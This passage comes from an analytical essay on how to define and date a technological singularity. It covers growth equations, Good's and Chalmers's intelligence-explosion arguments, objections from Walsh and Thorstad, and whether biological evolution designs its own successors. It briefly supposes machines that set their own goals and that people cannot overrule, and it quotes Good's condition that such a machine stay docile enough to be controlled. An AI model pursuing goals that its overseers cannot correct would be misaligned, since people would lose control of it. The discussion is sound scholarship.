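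Sandberg also finds a gap in Kurzweil's equations. In them, the resources that go into computing grow on their own at a steady exponential rate. If knowledge increased those resources, for instance by making the economy richer, the equations would give a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil's feedback through money seems to need this link. Some economists rule out such a singularity from the outset by requiring that knowledge never become infinite and never start from nothing at a definite date. Only e = 0 exactly satisfies both conditions. Sandberg sees no reason to require that such a simplified model hold for all time.

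*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) uses this difference to define a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. Kendiukhov prefers the strong version because people disagree about how to measure intelligence and what level would count, and a quantity that goes to infinity passes every level.

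In his model, people improve AI exponentially until AI becomes better at engineering than they are, and from then on growth follows the curve with e = 1. He measures machine intelligence by computing speed, and assumes that this speed doubles every 18 months and that humans start a hundred times ahead. The weak singularity then comes after ten years and the strong one about two years later, around 2030. He regards this estimate as a lower bound, partly because computing speed is not intelligence.

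Chance can undo the result, as Kendiukhov found in simulations with random shocks that grew along with the AI. Without shocks, the singularity came after 25 periods, but with them the date varied between 25 and 200, and some runs had not reached it when the simulation ended at 200. Strong shocks also made finite-time growth look exponential, so a record of exponential growth does not prove that e is zero.

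Kendiukhov accepts that AI cannot become infinitely intelligent, so the most that could happen is a very large burst of growth. He concedes that growth equations cannot determine how large a burst must be to count as a singularity, so someone has to choose a threshold.

### The population curve

The best-known fit of such a curve concerns people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They found that world population had followed, very nearly, the equation

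N = C/(T − t),

where T is the date in the title. This is the curve with e = 1. There were about three billion people in 1960, with 67 years to go, so C is about 200 billion. In early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the equation gives about two trillion people. The real number is a little over eight billion.

The economist Michael Kremer explained in 1993 why population might have grown in this way. In his model, more people have more ideas, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. Better technology raises output. Income per head stays at subsistence level, so all of the extra output goes to feed extra people, who have more ideas in turn. If A is technology, L is population and B is a constant, the first step is

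A′ = BLA.

Combined with the other two, it makes L′ proportional to L², which is again e = 1. Kremer tested the model on estimates going back to one million BC and found that the population growth rate had been roughly proportional to population size.

Sandberg reports that population has not fitted the curve since about 1970. The assumption of subsistence failed because, as people grew richer, they had fewer children and invested more in each, so extra output no longer led to extra people. The infinity had suggested a change of regime, and one did occur, but it came more than half a century before the predicted date, and growth slowed. The physicist Sergey Kapitza removed the infinity by adding a limit on how fast humans can reproduce, and in his version growth peaked around 2000.

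This failure does not rule out finite-time growth in technology. Sandberg describes an extension of Kremer's model in which capital also contributes to research. If the feedbacks from capital and existing knowledge are strong enough together, growth can become infinite in finite time even with a fixed population. Machines that did research would be capital of this kind. However, Hanson found that a few successive exponentials fit the history of world output better than a hyperbola does, which is some evidence against the whole family of curves.

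### The S-curve

Theodore Modis, the forecaster who places the singularity at an inflexion point, starts from the equation

X′ = r(K − X)X,

where K is an upper limit. While X is small, growth is practically exponential. The yearly increase is largest when X reaches half of K, and after that it shrinks as X levels off. The early part of the curve gives almost no sign of what is coming. When X is 1 per cent of K, a growth rate that started at 3 per cent has fallen only to 2.97 per cent, a difference too small to find in historical data.

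Modis grouped the milestones from his lists into 28 clusters. He assumed that a milestone added more complexity the sooner the next one followed. An S-curve fitted the result best, and it put the present about halfway through the history of the universe, close to the point of fastest change. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of change was doubling every decade. Modis replied by attacking Kurzweil's method and disputing that the data were independent. Both conclusions are insecure if the choice of milestones is as subjective as it appears.

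One advantage of defining the singularity as the inflexion point is that it identifies a single point without anyone having to choose a threshold. But nobody can locate that point with confidence until growth has slowed, and nothing dramatic happens there, since the pace of change is almost the same just before and after it.

Both sides expect growth to slow eventually. Sandberg points out that exponential growth in material resources must end even with space travel, because nothing travels faster than light and the volume of space a civilisation can reach therefore grows only with the cube of time. Kurzweil expects acceleration to continue until intelligence is using nearly all the matter and energy in our part of the universe for computing. Kurzweil and Modis therefore disagree mainly about how near the limit is, which the milestone data cannot show.

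### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines the singularity more narrowly, as a boundary beyond which improvements in computing and AI make the growth of the whole economy rise sharply. Statistics can help to show whether the economy is approaching that boundary. Nordhaus calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, while nothing remotely similar happened in the economy as a whole. He explains the difference by pointing out that electronic output cannot feed people and that production still needs labour, energy and materials.

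Growth therefore depends on how easily information can replace other goods and inputs. If people spend a larger share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, the fast-growing sector comes to dominate the economy and raises overall growth. If they spend a smaller share, the slow sectors dominate, and further progress in computing matters less and less. Easy substitution by consumers can raise overall growth only towards the rate of the fast sector. Unbounded growth requires that producers be able to replace labour and other ordinary inputs with information.

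Nordhaus tested the consumer side with American data on 89 kinds of spending from 1929 to 2012. On the whole, goods that became relatively cheaper took a smaller share of spending, which is the opposite of what a singularity requires.

He also looked for signs in production. Futurism, reporting on an earlier version of the paper, counted seven indicators, including faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital and an accelerating fall in the price of capital goods. Only two of the seven were met. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion post, lists six tests in the version published in 2021. One is that productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches, but it was slowing down. Another is that capital's share of income should approach 100 per cent as machines replace workers. According to the post, the overall conclusion is that there will be no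 singularity before 2100.

These tests are good at detecting a gradual approach but much weaker at detecting a sudden change. On the curve with e = 1, annual growth rises from 3 to 4.3 per cent within a decade, which national statistics would probably show. In Kendiukhov's model, growth remains exponential until AI becomes a better engineer than humans, and the infinity follows about two years later. Economic data might give almost no warning of that, even if AI research were already speeding up.

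## Technology that designs its own successors

In Kendiukhov's model, growth changes once AI is a better engineer than the people who build it. The successor criterion defines the singularity by who or what designs the next generation of machines, so it treats this kind of advance in AI as the singularity itself, whatever happens to growth afterwards.

The idea has no single author and is older than the word "singularity". In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), the English writer Samuel Butler compared the progress of industry with Darwin's theory of evolution and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" (quoted on Singularity Weblog). Butler's successors are machines made by people, whereas the successor criterion requires machines to both design and build the next machine.

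### Machines that build machines

In a 1948 lecture, von Neumann considered machines that build other machines. He started from a common-sense objection that a builder seems to need to be more complicated than its product, because it must contain a full description of the product and the equipment to read the description and carry it out. Each generation would then be simpler than the last. Machine tools fit this pattern, since a lathe is more complicated than the screws it cuts, but living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants become more complicated.

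To show how a machine could do the same, von Neumann imagined an automaton surrounded by loose components. It has four parts:

- A constructor reads the coded description of a machine and builds that machine.
- A copier duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- A controller runs the constructor and then the copier, and puts the new description inside the new machine.
- A tape holds a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

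The copier duplicates the tape, which avoids the endless regress that would arise if the tape had to describe itself. The automaton therefore produces a second automaton that can also reproduce. If someone adds a plan for an extra device to the tape, the offspring has that device and is more complicated than its parent.

Von Neumann concluded that machines below some threshold of complexity can produce only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can produce ones that are equally complex or more so. He had no precise measure of complexity and did not say where the threshold lies, but his automaton is a counterexample to the claim that a machine can never build its equal.

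However, the automaton only carries out the plan on its tape and does not design anything itself, so a better offspring requires a better plan. That plan could come from an engineer, a lucky copying error or a machine that can design.

### Good's argument

In Isaac Asimov's 1956 short story *The Last Question*, computers come to design and build their own successors. Some people credit Asimov with the concept of the singularity for that reason, according to the wiki Cyborg Anthropology. In the later ages of the story, humans play no part in this work, and each computer gathers data for a million years or more before making a more capable successor. The computers still keep working on a question that people asked the first of them, about whether anything can stop the universe from running down.

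I. J. Good turned the idea into a forecast. In a lecture, Good (1959) suggested that once people had a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, they could have it design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, give or take a factor of 1.5. He also expected mechanical brains to be of little use until they approached a critical size, so very little time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones.

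The better-known version of the argument came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
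4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often quote this conclusion without the condition.

The step to "even better machines" requires further argument. Suppose people build the best machine they can, and it is better at design than they are. It can then design a machine better than their best, and so better than itself, if a better machine is possible. This works only if the machine surpasses its actual designers, who would be a large team, but Good's definition compares it only with individuals. Many copies of the machine working together might surpass the team.

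Good's step from machines that design better machines to an intelligence explosion is weaker. Each new machine might be only slightly better than the last, or take a century to design, and Good gives no reason to expect larger or faster gains.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out a more careful version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

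- There will be AI, within centuries.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+, within decades of it.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++, again within decades.

Each premise comes with the condition that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision not to build these machines.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. For the second, he argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can keep improving. Having children also creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can easily extend that method to produce something greater. Human engineers could therefore do everything the first two premises require, and only the last premise requires machines to design machines.

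Chalmers bases that last premise on his proportionality thesis, which holds that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence doubles within eight generations and increases tenfold within 25. If the gains shrink from one generation to the next, intelligence may never reach those levels. Chalmers recognised this possible obstacle, and most of the later dispute is about it.

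### Grout's four parts

Grout's process-based definition has four parts, from automated design and production to evolution, and does not mention intelligence. The table shows what he found missing from each part in 2018.

| Part | What was missing in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Design | Software that could design a complete product, without people mediating between one piece of software and the next |
| Production | A supply of raw materials that ran without people, or machinery able to find its own |
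| Replication | A way to turn a finished design straight into hardware, without anyone resetting the machinery |
| Evolution | A purpose to guide the changes from one generation to the next, and something responsible for pursuing it |

The first two gaps are engineering problems, though Grout thought that connecting design to production might also require a leap of faith, because people would have to let a factory build whatever the software had designed. He described the problem with evolution in terms of optimisation. An optimisation program needs an objective function, a formula that scores each candidate, and it is unclear where a self-copying factory would get one.

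Grout's test, a 3D printer that copies and then improves itself, avoids the gap in design because it ignores how the printer arrived at the plan. But the printer still needs a supply of whatever its descendants will be made of, and nobody can list those materials in advance. Grout suggests that the printer might have to move about and forage. He also asks why a printer would want to improve its copies, and concedes that the answer may reintroduce intelligence into the test.

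The printer combines von Neumann's automaton with a small improvement to the plan, but an improvement that small is a problem for the test. A printer whose descendants print more and more smoothly for ten generations and then stop improving would pass, but few people would call that a turning point in history. The test therefore needs a condition on how far the improvement can go. Requiring intelligence is one way to set that condition, since an intelligent designer could change more than the smoothness of the plastic.

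### What the words require

The phrase "technology designs its own successors" can describe anything from ordinary engineering software to Asimov's computers, depending on how strictly one interprets each word.

"Technology" could mean a particular machine or the whole industrial system. Grout notes that engineers could not lay out many electronic components without computers "optimizing their successors". This is true of computers as a class, though no single computer designs the one that will replace it. If "technology" also includes engineers and their companies, then it has designed its successors for as long as there have been engineers. The criterion therefore has to separate the machines from the people who work with them, which is difficult when they work closely together.

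"Designs" can refer to a narrow task or a broad one. A layout program receives a list of components, their connections and a quantity to minimise, such as total wire length, and searches for a good arrangement. An engineer who designs a chip also decides what the chip should do and which compromises to accept. Whether a process without foresight, such as natural selection, can design anything is a separate question.

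"Its own" may mean only that the successor belongs to the same line, as in "its own offspring", or it may mean that the technology pursues goals that nobody else has given it. Every goal comes from somewhere, though, and people still count as having goals of their own even though they get them partly from their genes and upbringing. A workable test for the second sense is whether anyone outside the line chooses what the next version should be good at, or could overrule the choice.

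A technology's successor must itself be able to design, or the line ends after one step. A program that designs a better bridge has not designed its successor, because a bridge cannot do the program's work. Designing a successor is also different from producing one. Programmers routinely use one version of a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions, to translate the next version. The old version produces the new one from code that people wrote.

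The table ranks the readings from weakest to strongest. Each row adds something to the one above it.

| Reading | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted design | Solve parts of the design, such as the layout of a chip | Decide what to make, connect the steps and build the result |
| Delegated design | Design the whole successor to goals that people set | Set the goals, provide the means and decide when to stop |
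| Independent goals | Also decide what the successor should be good at | Provide factories, materials and power |
| Independent production | Also build the successor and obtain what it needs | Nothing that the line depends on |
| Sustained improvement | Also make each generation better than the last, for many generations | Nothing that the line depends on |

Assisted design was routine long before 2018, so it fails the requirement that no past event satisfy the definition. In delegated design, as in the imagined laboratory at the beginning, a program writes its own next version while people choose the aims. This would be new, and an observer could check for it by watching what the staff do. Independent goals are harder to check from outside, because software free to choose its own goals may happen to choose the ones its owners wanted.

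Independent production matters less for software than for printers, because a program can copy itself in seconds if it has a computer to run on. It depends on factories only when it needs more or better computers, and those factories are among the most complicated in the world. An observer could confirm sustained improvement only after many generations, well after it began.

The rows could come in a different order. A factory could build and improve its own successors indefinitely while people went on setting its goals, which is roughly what Good hoped for in 1959. Neither his explosion nor Asimov's line of computers requires machines with independent goals, so the strong sense of "its own" adds a requirement that the classic accounts leave out. Whether machines meet that requirement matters a great deal for who controls the outcome, but we can infer little from it about how fast or how far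 they will improve.

The related term "recursive self-improvement" has a similar range. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, uses it "very inclusively" to cover both cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it. The AI may modify its own files or build an entirely new system, and progress may explode, speed up by some fixed multiple or soon fizzle out. This breadth is useful for studying the process because researchers do not have to assume the result. However, the term cannot be used to date a singularity, since the process in this sense began when AI first gave its developers a little help.

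### Succession without an explosion

Many writers treat the successor criterion and the intelligence explosion as one, although a machine could redesign itself to become more intelligent without its intelligence growing exponentially. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) describes the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself in this way and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially.

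Suppose that the first generation takes two years to design and build, and that each later generation takes r times as long as the one before. The first n generations then take

2(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) years.

The table gives this total for four values of r.

| Generations completed | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 5 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 10 | 14.9 |
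| 10 | just under 4 | 13.0 | 20 | 51.9 |
| 20 | just under 4 | 17.6 | 40 | 373 |
| Infinitely many | 4 | 20 | never | never |

Machines design their own successors in every column. With r = 0.5, all the generations fit within four years. With r = 1, a new generation appears every two years forever, about the pace at which people have improved computer chips. With r = 1.2, the twentieth generation takes 64 years. Asimov's computers also design their successors, but each generation takes a million years or more.

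The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed the case with r = 0.5 in 1985. Engineers have doubled computing speeds roughly every two years. If machines did this work, each doubling would make the machines work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* generalises this example. Capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if two conditions both hold:

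- The generation times must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.
- The gains must add up without limit.

Both conditions must hold. If every generation takes a year, capability stays finite at every date, even if each generation squares the capability of the one before. If the generation times shrink fast enough, even a small fixed gain per generation is enough for capability to grow without limit in a finite time. But if the times shrink too slowly, their total still grows without limit, as it does when the second generation takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on.

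This result changes the conclusion drawn from the equation x′ = kxᵉ⁺¹, in which x becomes infinite in a finite time whenever e is above zero. The equation assumes that every gain feeds back instantly. Real designers need time to use one gain to produce the next, and if that time cannot fall below some minimum, growth may be faster than exponential for a while but will never reach infinity in a finite time.

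If Solomonoff's generations could never take less than a week, the first seven would take a little under four years in total, and the eighth would reach the minimum. From then on there would be 52 generations a year. The rate would never become infinite, but people living through it might still find the pace alarming.

The minimum time for an improvement depends on what the machines are improving. Developing a successor to the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades. Developing a better method for an AI model's main training run takes months. A program can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but according to the paper, such quick changes will probably soon stop bringing benefits if the model itself stays the same.

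### Objections to the explosion

In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which Riley Harris has summarised, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that rapid, sustained growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs much better evidence than anyone has offered. Walsh and Thorstad could both be right even if machines one day designed all their own successors.

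One of Walsh's objections does concern design. He argues that being intelligent at a task differs from being able to improve that intelligence. Neural networks that had become very good at recognising speech had done nothing to improve neural networks, and people had made all the improvements by hard work. People also improve at a particular task much more easily than they improve at learning in general. Average scores on intelligence tests have risen over the past century, but slowly.

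The objection shows that a machine could be superhuman at many tasks without being a superhuman designer, but it does not apply to Good's machine, which by definition surpasses people at everything, including designing machines. Walsh's example is also dated. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites 2022 work in which an AI system found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. The comparison with people is weak too, because software can be edited and tested in ways that a brain cannot.

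Walsh also doubts that human intelligence is a special level beyond which improvement accelerates. He sees it as one part of a range that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. Defenders of the idea reply that the human level matters because people are the current designers. A machine less capable than they are adds little to their work, while a more capable one can replace them. Walsh answers that this assumes people are intelligent enough to design such a machine. His objection is fair, because von Neumann's threshold of complexity may have a counterpart for minds, and nobody has shown which side of it we are on.

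Diminishing returns are a more serious problem. Walsh points out that if each generation improves by half as much as the last, the machine may keep improving forever without doubling its intelligence. For example, a machine that starts with an intelligence of 1 and gains ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on gets closer and closer to 2.

Gains can shrink with each generation and still add up without limit. If a machine starts at a capability of 1 and gains ½, then ⅓, then ¼ and so on, it passes 2 after three generations but takes more than 12,000 to reach 10. Diminishing returns therefore do not rule out unlimited improvement, but they may make it so slow that an explosion would require extremely short generations.

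Thorstad's evidence for diminishing returns comes from computer chips. Their capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by one leading estimate, research productivity in the industry fell eighteen-fold over the same period. Companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on researchers and equipment.

These figures do not settle the matter in Thorstad's favour. At two years per doubling, the period contains about 21 or 22 doublings, so an eighteen-fold rise in research effort comes to about 14 per cent more effort for each doubling. If the researchers were programs running on the chips, each doubling of capacity would provide 100 per cent more effort, far more than the 14 per cent needed to keep that pace. Each doubling would then take about 57 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from two years, all the doublings would fit within about five years.

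Among other simplifications, the calculation treats twice the research effort as twice the progress, although researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. It also assumes that progress never has to wait for factories or experiments. Still, it shows that an explosion is possible despite falling productivity if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Commenters on Harris's summary used economic theory to make the same point. A defender of Thorstad's paper replied that Thorstad treats diminishing returns as only one of several grounds for doubt and then asks for a strong argument on the other side.

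Faster chips may also do little to increase intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, and Thorstad observes that computers have not become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in hardware has brought only linear gains in performance.

How damaging that is depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ratings of chess programs have risen in a roughly straight line, but every 400 points on the Elo scale multiply the expected odds of winning by ten. The same progress is therefore linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Walsh himself notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Switching to a logarithmic scale cannot turn finite growth into infinite growth or the reverse, because a number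 grows without limit exactly when its logarithm does. But "exponential growth in intelligence" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

Thorstad also attacks the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports it with the example of Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person but designed a system, the computer, far more capable than anything that person could have produced. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that the thesis held at one point, but the argument needs it to hold at every step up to AI++. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design the first computer.

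That criticism is correct, and it also limits what sceptics can claim. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that no measurement over a finite period can confirm or exclude eventual runaway growth without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve, because the outcome depends on every later step. The chip industry's record covers a finite period, so it can't settle the question without such assumptions either.

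Both critics expect physical limits to stop any explosion eventually. Walsh adds that some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even exponential improvement in computers would barely help, and that others have no general solution. But he accepts that much of AI works by finding good answers where perfect ones are out of reach, and nobody has shown that designing a somewhat better machine is either kind of problem. The limits on intelligence might lie just above the human level or far beyond it, and Walsh does not claim to know which.

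Bottlenecks could slow the process well before it reached any such limit. Progress in AI depends on several inputs, including computing power, algorithms and data, and Thorstad argues that a single input that is hard to improve can hold back the rest. If machines did nine-tenths of the work a thousand times faster but the remaining tenth no faster, the whole would go only about ten times faster. A commenter on Harris's summary objected that the inputs can partly replace one another. For instance, developers who run short of data can use more computing power to generate some, or look for algorithms that need less. This is plausible for software, but it is harder to see what could replace a factory that takes years to build.

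Ramez Naam, a technologist whom Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argued in 2010 that companies such as Intel already improve themselves without runaway growth. In his view, growth that feeds on itself also tends to produce forces that slow it down. Intel's engineers design new chips using computers that contain the old ones, so each generation of chips helps produce the next. But better chips do not make the engineers think faster, and as long as their work limits the pace, that pace gives little indication of how fast the process would go without them.

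## Whether biological evolution counts

Living things have produced their own successors for about four billion years without engineers. A bacterium copies itself using materials it finds, and nobody supplies its goals, manufacturing equipment or power. Von Neumann's automaton needed a better plan before it could produce better offspring, and in bacteria copying errors occasionally provide one. Useful errors accumulate over many generations, and some descendants of early single cells can now write computer programs.

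If biological evolution satisfies the successor criterion, the singularity happened billions of years ago, and the criterion fails the test that no past event should satisfy it. If evolution does not satisfy it, anyone who uses the criterion has to say whether organisms are excluded because they are not technology, because nothing designed them, or for some other reason.

### One process from molecules to machines

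Kurzweil, who regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, divides the whole process into six epochs according to where information is stored.

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of nerve cells |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Human technology that has absorbed the methods of biology |
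| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

Each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the previous one to create the next, a process Kurzweil calls indirection. Evolution guided by DNA produced brains, and human brains, with the help of an opposable thumb, produced technology. In some sense, therefore, every epoch has produced its successor.

Kurzweil places the singularity in the future and expects it to begin with the fifth epoch. He thinks the recent epochs differ from earlier ones mainly in their pace. The most advanced mammals added about one cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, while computer capacity was doubling about every year when he wrote. His view that the whole process is continuous is compatible with a future singularity only because he dates the singularity by acceleration and by the merger of people with machines.

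Samuel Butler described a similar continuity in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius". He wrote that a mechanical kingdom had arisen after the mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms, and that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He gave the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as an example of a rudimentary organ. It had once been a broad, flat foot that kept the hot bowl off the table, and it had shrunk as smokers stopped needing it.

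If evolution created people and people are creating their own successors, as Butler claimed, the whole chain is one lineage that has been producing successors since life began. But Butler did not think machines could yet produce successors alone. He noted that machinery already helped to make machinery but still depended on people for "the parturition of their young", and a fertile union between two steam engines seemed very remote to him. By 1863, then, the lineage as a whole had met something like the successor criterion, although its mechanical branch had not yet done so.

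The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in his 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* that evolution designs things, which neither Kurzweil's epochs nor Butler's kingdoms show. A bird's wing is good engineering by any ordinary standard. Its parts have identifiable functions, and a random arrangement of the same materials would almost certainly not fly. Dennett described natural selection as an algorithm, a procedure whose steps are so simple that they require no understanding. Organisms copy themselves with variations, and the variants that do worse leave fewer copies, which produces design without a designer. There can be a reason for a wing's shape even if nobody thought of that reason before biologists did.

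Dennett's argument makes it hard to exclude organisms on the ground that no mind planned them. But it also makes natural selection the designer, rather than any single organism. A bacterium copies itself, while the design work happens across a whole population over many generations. Since a successor must itself be able to design, evolution meets the criterion only if its products can take over the designing or change how it is done.

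### Purpose and foresight

Many people would say that organisms are not technology, because technology consists of artefacts, things that someone made for a purpose. A spear is for hunting because its maker intended that use, whereas no one intended a use for bacteria.

The strict definition fits ordinary usage, but it could exclude the machines that the successor criterion is about. An automatic factory could build a slightly better one, which could do the same, and so on for a thousand generations after the last person had left. Unless the factories had purposes of their own, nobody would have made the thousandth one for a purpose. Under the strict definition, the factories would therefore stop counting as technology once they no longer depended on people.

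A definition by ancestry avoids the problem. Something is technological if an intelligent maker produced it, or if it descends from such a thing by copying or design. The thousandth factory then counts and a wild bacterium does not. The definition is substrate-neutral, since a cell that chemists assembled from scratch would count as well. (Organisms that people have bred or altered are harder to classify.)

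The drawback is that the answer depends on history. In 1973 the biologist Francis Crick and the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested that another civilisation might have deliberately sent microbes to the young Earth. If it had, all life here would count as technology because of its ancestry, and the singularity might lie billions of years in the past, even though every organism would be exactly as it is now. Many ordinary words depend on history in the same way, though. A forged banknote is a forgery because of who made it, even if it is identical to a real one.

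Another objection is that selection has no goal and no foresight, so it has to try out each variant in the real world. It also builds on whatever is already there, which sometimes produces designs no engineer would choose. In a giraffe, a nerve that connects the brain to the voice box runs down the neck into the chest and back up again, a detour of several metres.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization and the Singularity*, contrasts natural selection, which needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, with a programmer, who can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. But slow, wasteful design may still be design, and Yudkowsky counts both natural selection and human intelligence as optimisation processes, which find very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. For example, very few arrangements of a car's atoms could travel, and very few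 arrangements of a cat's could hunt. So he needs some other reason to think that self-improving AI would break with everything evolution has done.

### The level that evolution left alone

He finds it in the difference between two levels. The object level contains the things that improve, such as cats and butterflies. The meta level is the procedure that improves them, which in biology means mutation, recombination and selection. A cat is vastly more complicated than that procedure.

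According to Yudkowsky, the products of evolution have hardly ever changed how evolution works. Each adaptation makes others possible, so the products improve at an accelerating rate, but the simple search that finds them stays the same. He compares evolution to someone jumping from island to island. The jumper makes progress because good islands tend to be near better ones, even though the jumper's legs never change.

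People are in much the same position. Scientists build on earlier science, but their brains have the same parts as those of the first farmers. Writing and the experimental method help people think but change the brain only superficially. An AI that understood its whole design and could rewrite it would have no such protected level. The machine code and the laws of physics would stay fixed, but they would not be doing the optimising.

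Evolution's failure to change its own method is a better reason for excluding it than its lack of purpose or foresight, because the same test applies to both machines and organisms. A program that improved bridges for a million years without changing its own method would also be excluded.

The objection depends on evolution's method having stayed nearly constant. But a population's capacity to produce variation that selection can use, which biologists call "evolvability", itself evolves. Yudkowsky admits three exceptions to his rule: cells, DNA and sexual recombination. He regards them as rare and not very clever, the kind of idea a good programmer would have in the first ten minutes.

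A simple change to a method can still have a very large effect. Sexual reproduction, for example, lets a descendant inherit two useful mutations that arose in different members of a population. Without it, the descendants of one individual have to displace those of the other, and the missing mutation must then arise again among them.

The physicist David MacKay estimated the advantage of sexual reproduction in a 2003 textbook. In his model, a genome has G sites, each in a good or a bad state, and fitness is the number of good ones. The fitter half of the offspring survive in each generation. Starting from random genomes, the number of generations needed to get nearly every site right is roughly proportional to G without sex and to √G with it. For a million sites, sex makes the search about a thousand times faster. Real genes interact, so the true advantage may be much smaller.

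Smaller changes to the method are not rare. Since 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving separately in his laboratory. Within 50,000 generations, six had acquired much higher mutation rates, in some cases about a hundred times the original. The genes that control the copying and repair of DNA are themselves part of the DNA, so selection can alter how often it gets new variants to act on.

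In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader observed that people who write evolutionary programs have to think hard about how to represent candidate solutions, because random changes to a badly chosen representation hardly ever improve anything. Evolution somehow arrived at a representation that worked, and the same basic biochemistry later proved flexible enough to produce human brains. Another reader pointed out that animals influence evolution by choosing their mates. Learning also influences evolution, because a new habit can change which genes are useful. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Yudkowsky replied that the Baldwin effect was probably nowhere near as significant as sex or science.

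His claim is therefore too strong. Evolution has changed its own method several times, and at least one of those changes may have sped it up enormously. But no organism before humans could examine the method and look for a better one. A higher mutation rate changes only one parameter of the existing method and doesn't make a bacterium any better able to invent sexual reproduction.

The difference between evolution and a self-rewriting AI is therefore one of degree, and Yudkowsky writes of *almost* entirely protected levels. Dating the singularity by his account requires deciding how much of its own method a process must be able to rewrite. Sexual reproduction met a very low standard more than a billion years ago, but nothing had met the standard of complete self-revision when he wrote.

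Even Yudkowsky does not treat the singularity as the first break of its kind. In his dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, a believer tries to persuade a sceptic that the newly evolved human brain will transform the world, citing the first replicator as a precedent.

### An antenna that evolved

Engineers use variation and selection too, which makes it harder to deny that evolution designs. The three small satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched in 2006, carried antennas that an evolutionary program had produced. The program began with random sets of instructions for extending and bending a wire. A simulator scored the resulting antennas on how well they would send and receive signals at the required frequencies and angles. The program kept the better ones, varied and recombined their instructions, and repeated the process many times. When the planned orbit changed, the engineers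 revised the requirements and evolved a new antenna within about a month.

The program generated its variants as blindly as nature does, but it is natural to say that it designed the antenna, since no engineer drew it. The antenna is not the program's successor, but it raises the question of whether blind variation can be part of design. If it can't, the program did not design the antenna, and if it can, evolution's blindness is no reason to deny that it designs organisms.

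- **Both the program and natural selection design.** This is Dennett's position, and it is consistent. If organisms also count as technology, the singularity is about as old as life, and the criterion is useless for forecasting.
- **Neither designs.** The engineers designed the antenna, and the program only searched. But then a line of machines that improved by blind trial and error would never meet the criterion, even if it left every human engineer behind. The same ruling might exclude current programs that use language models to propose variants and then select the best.
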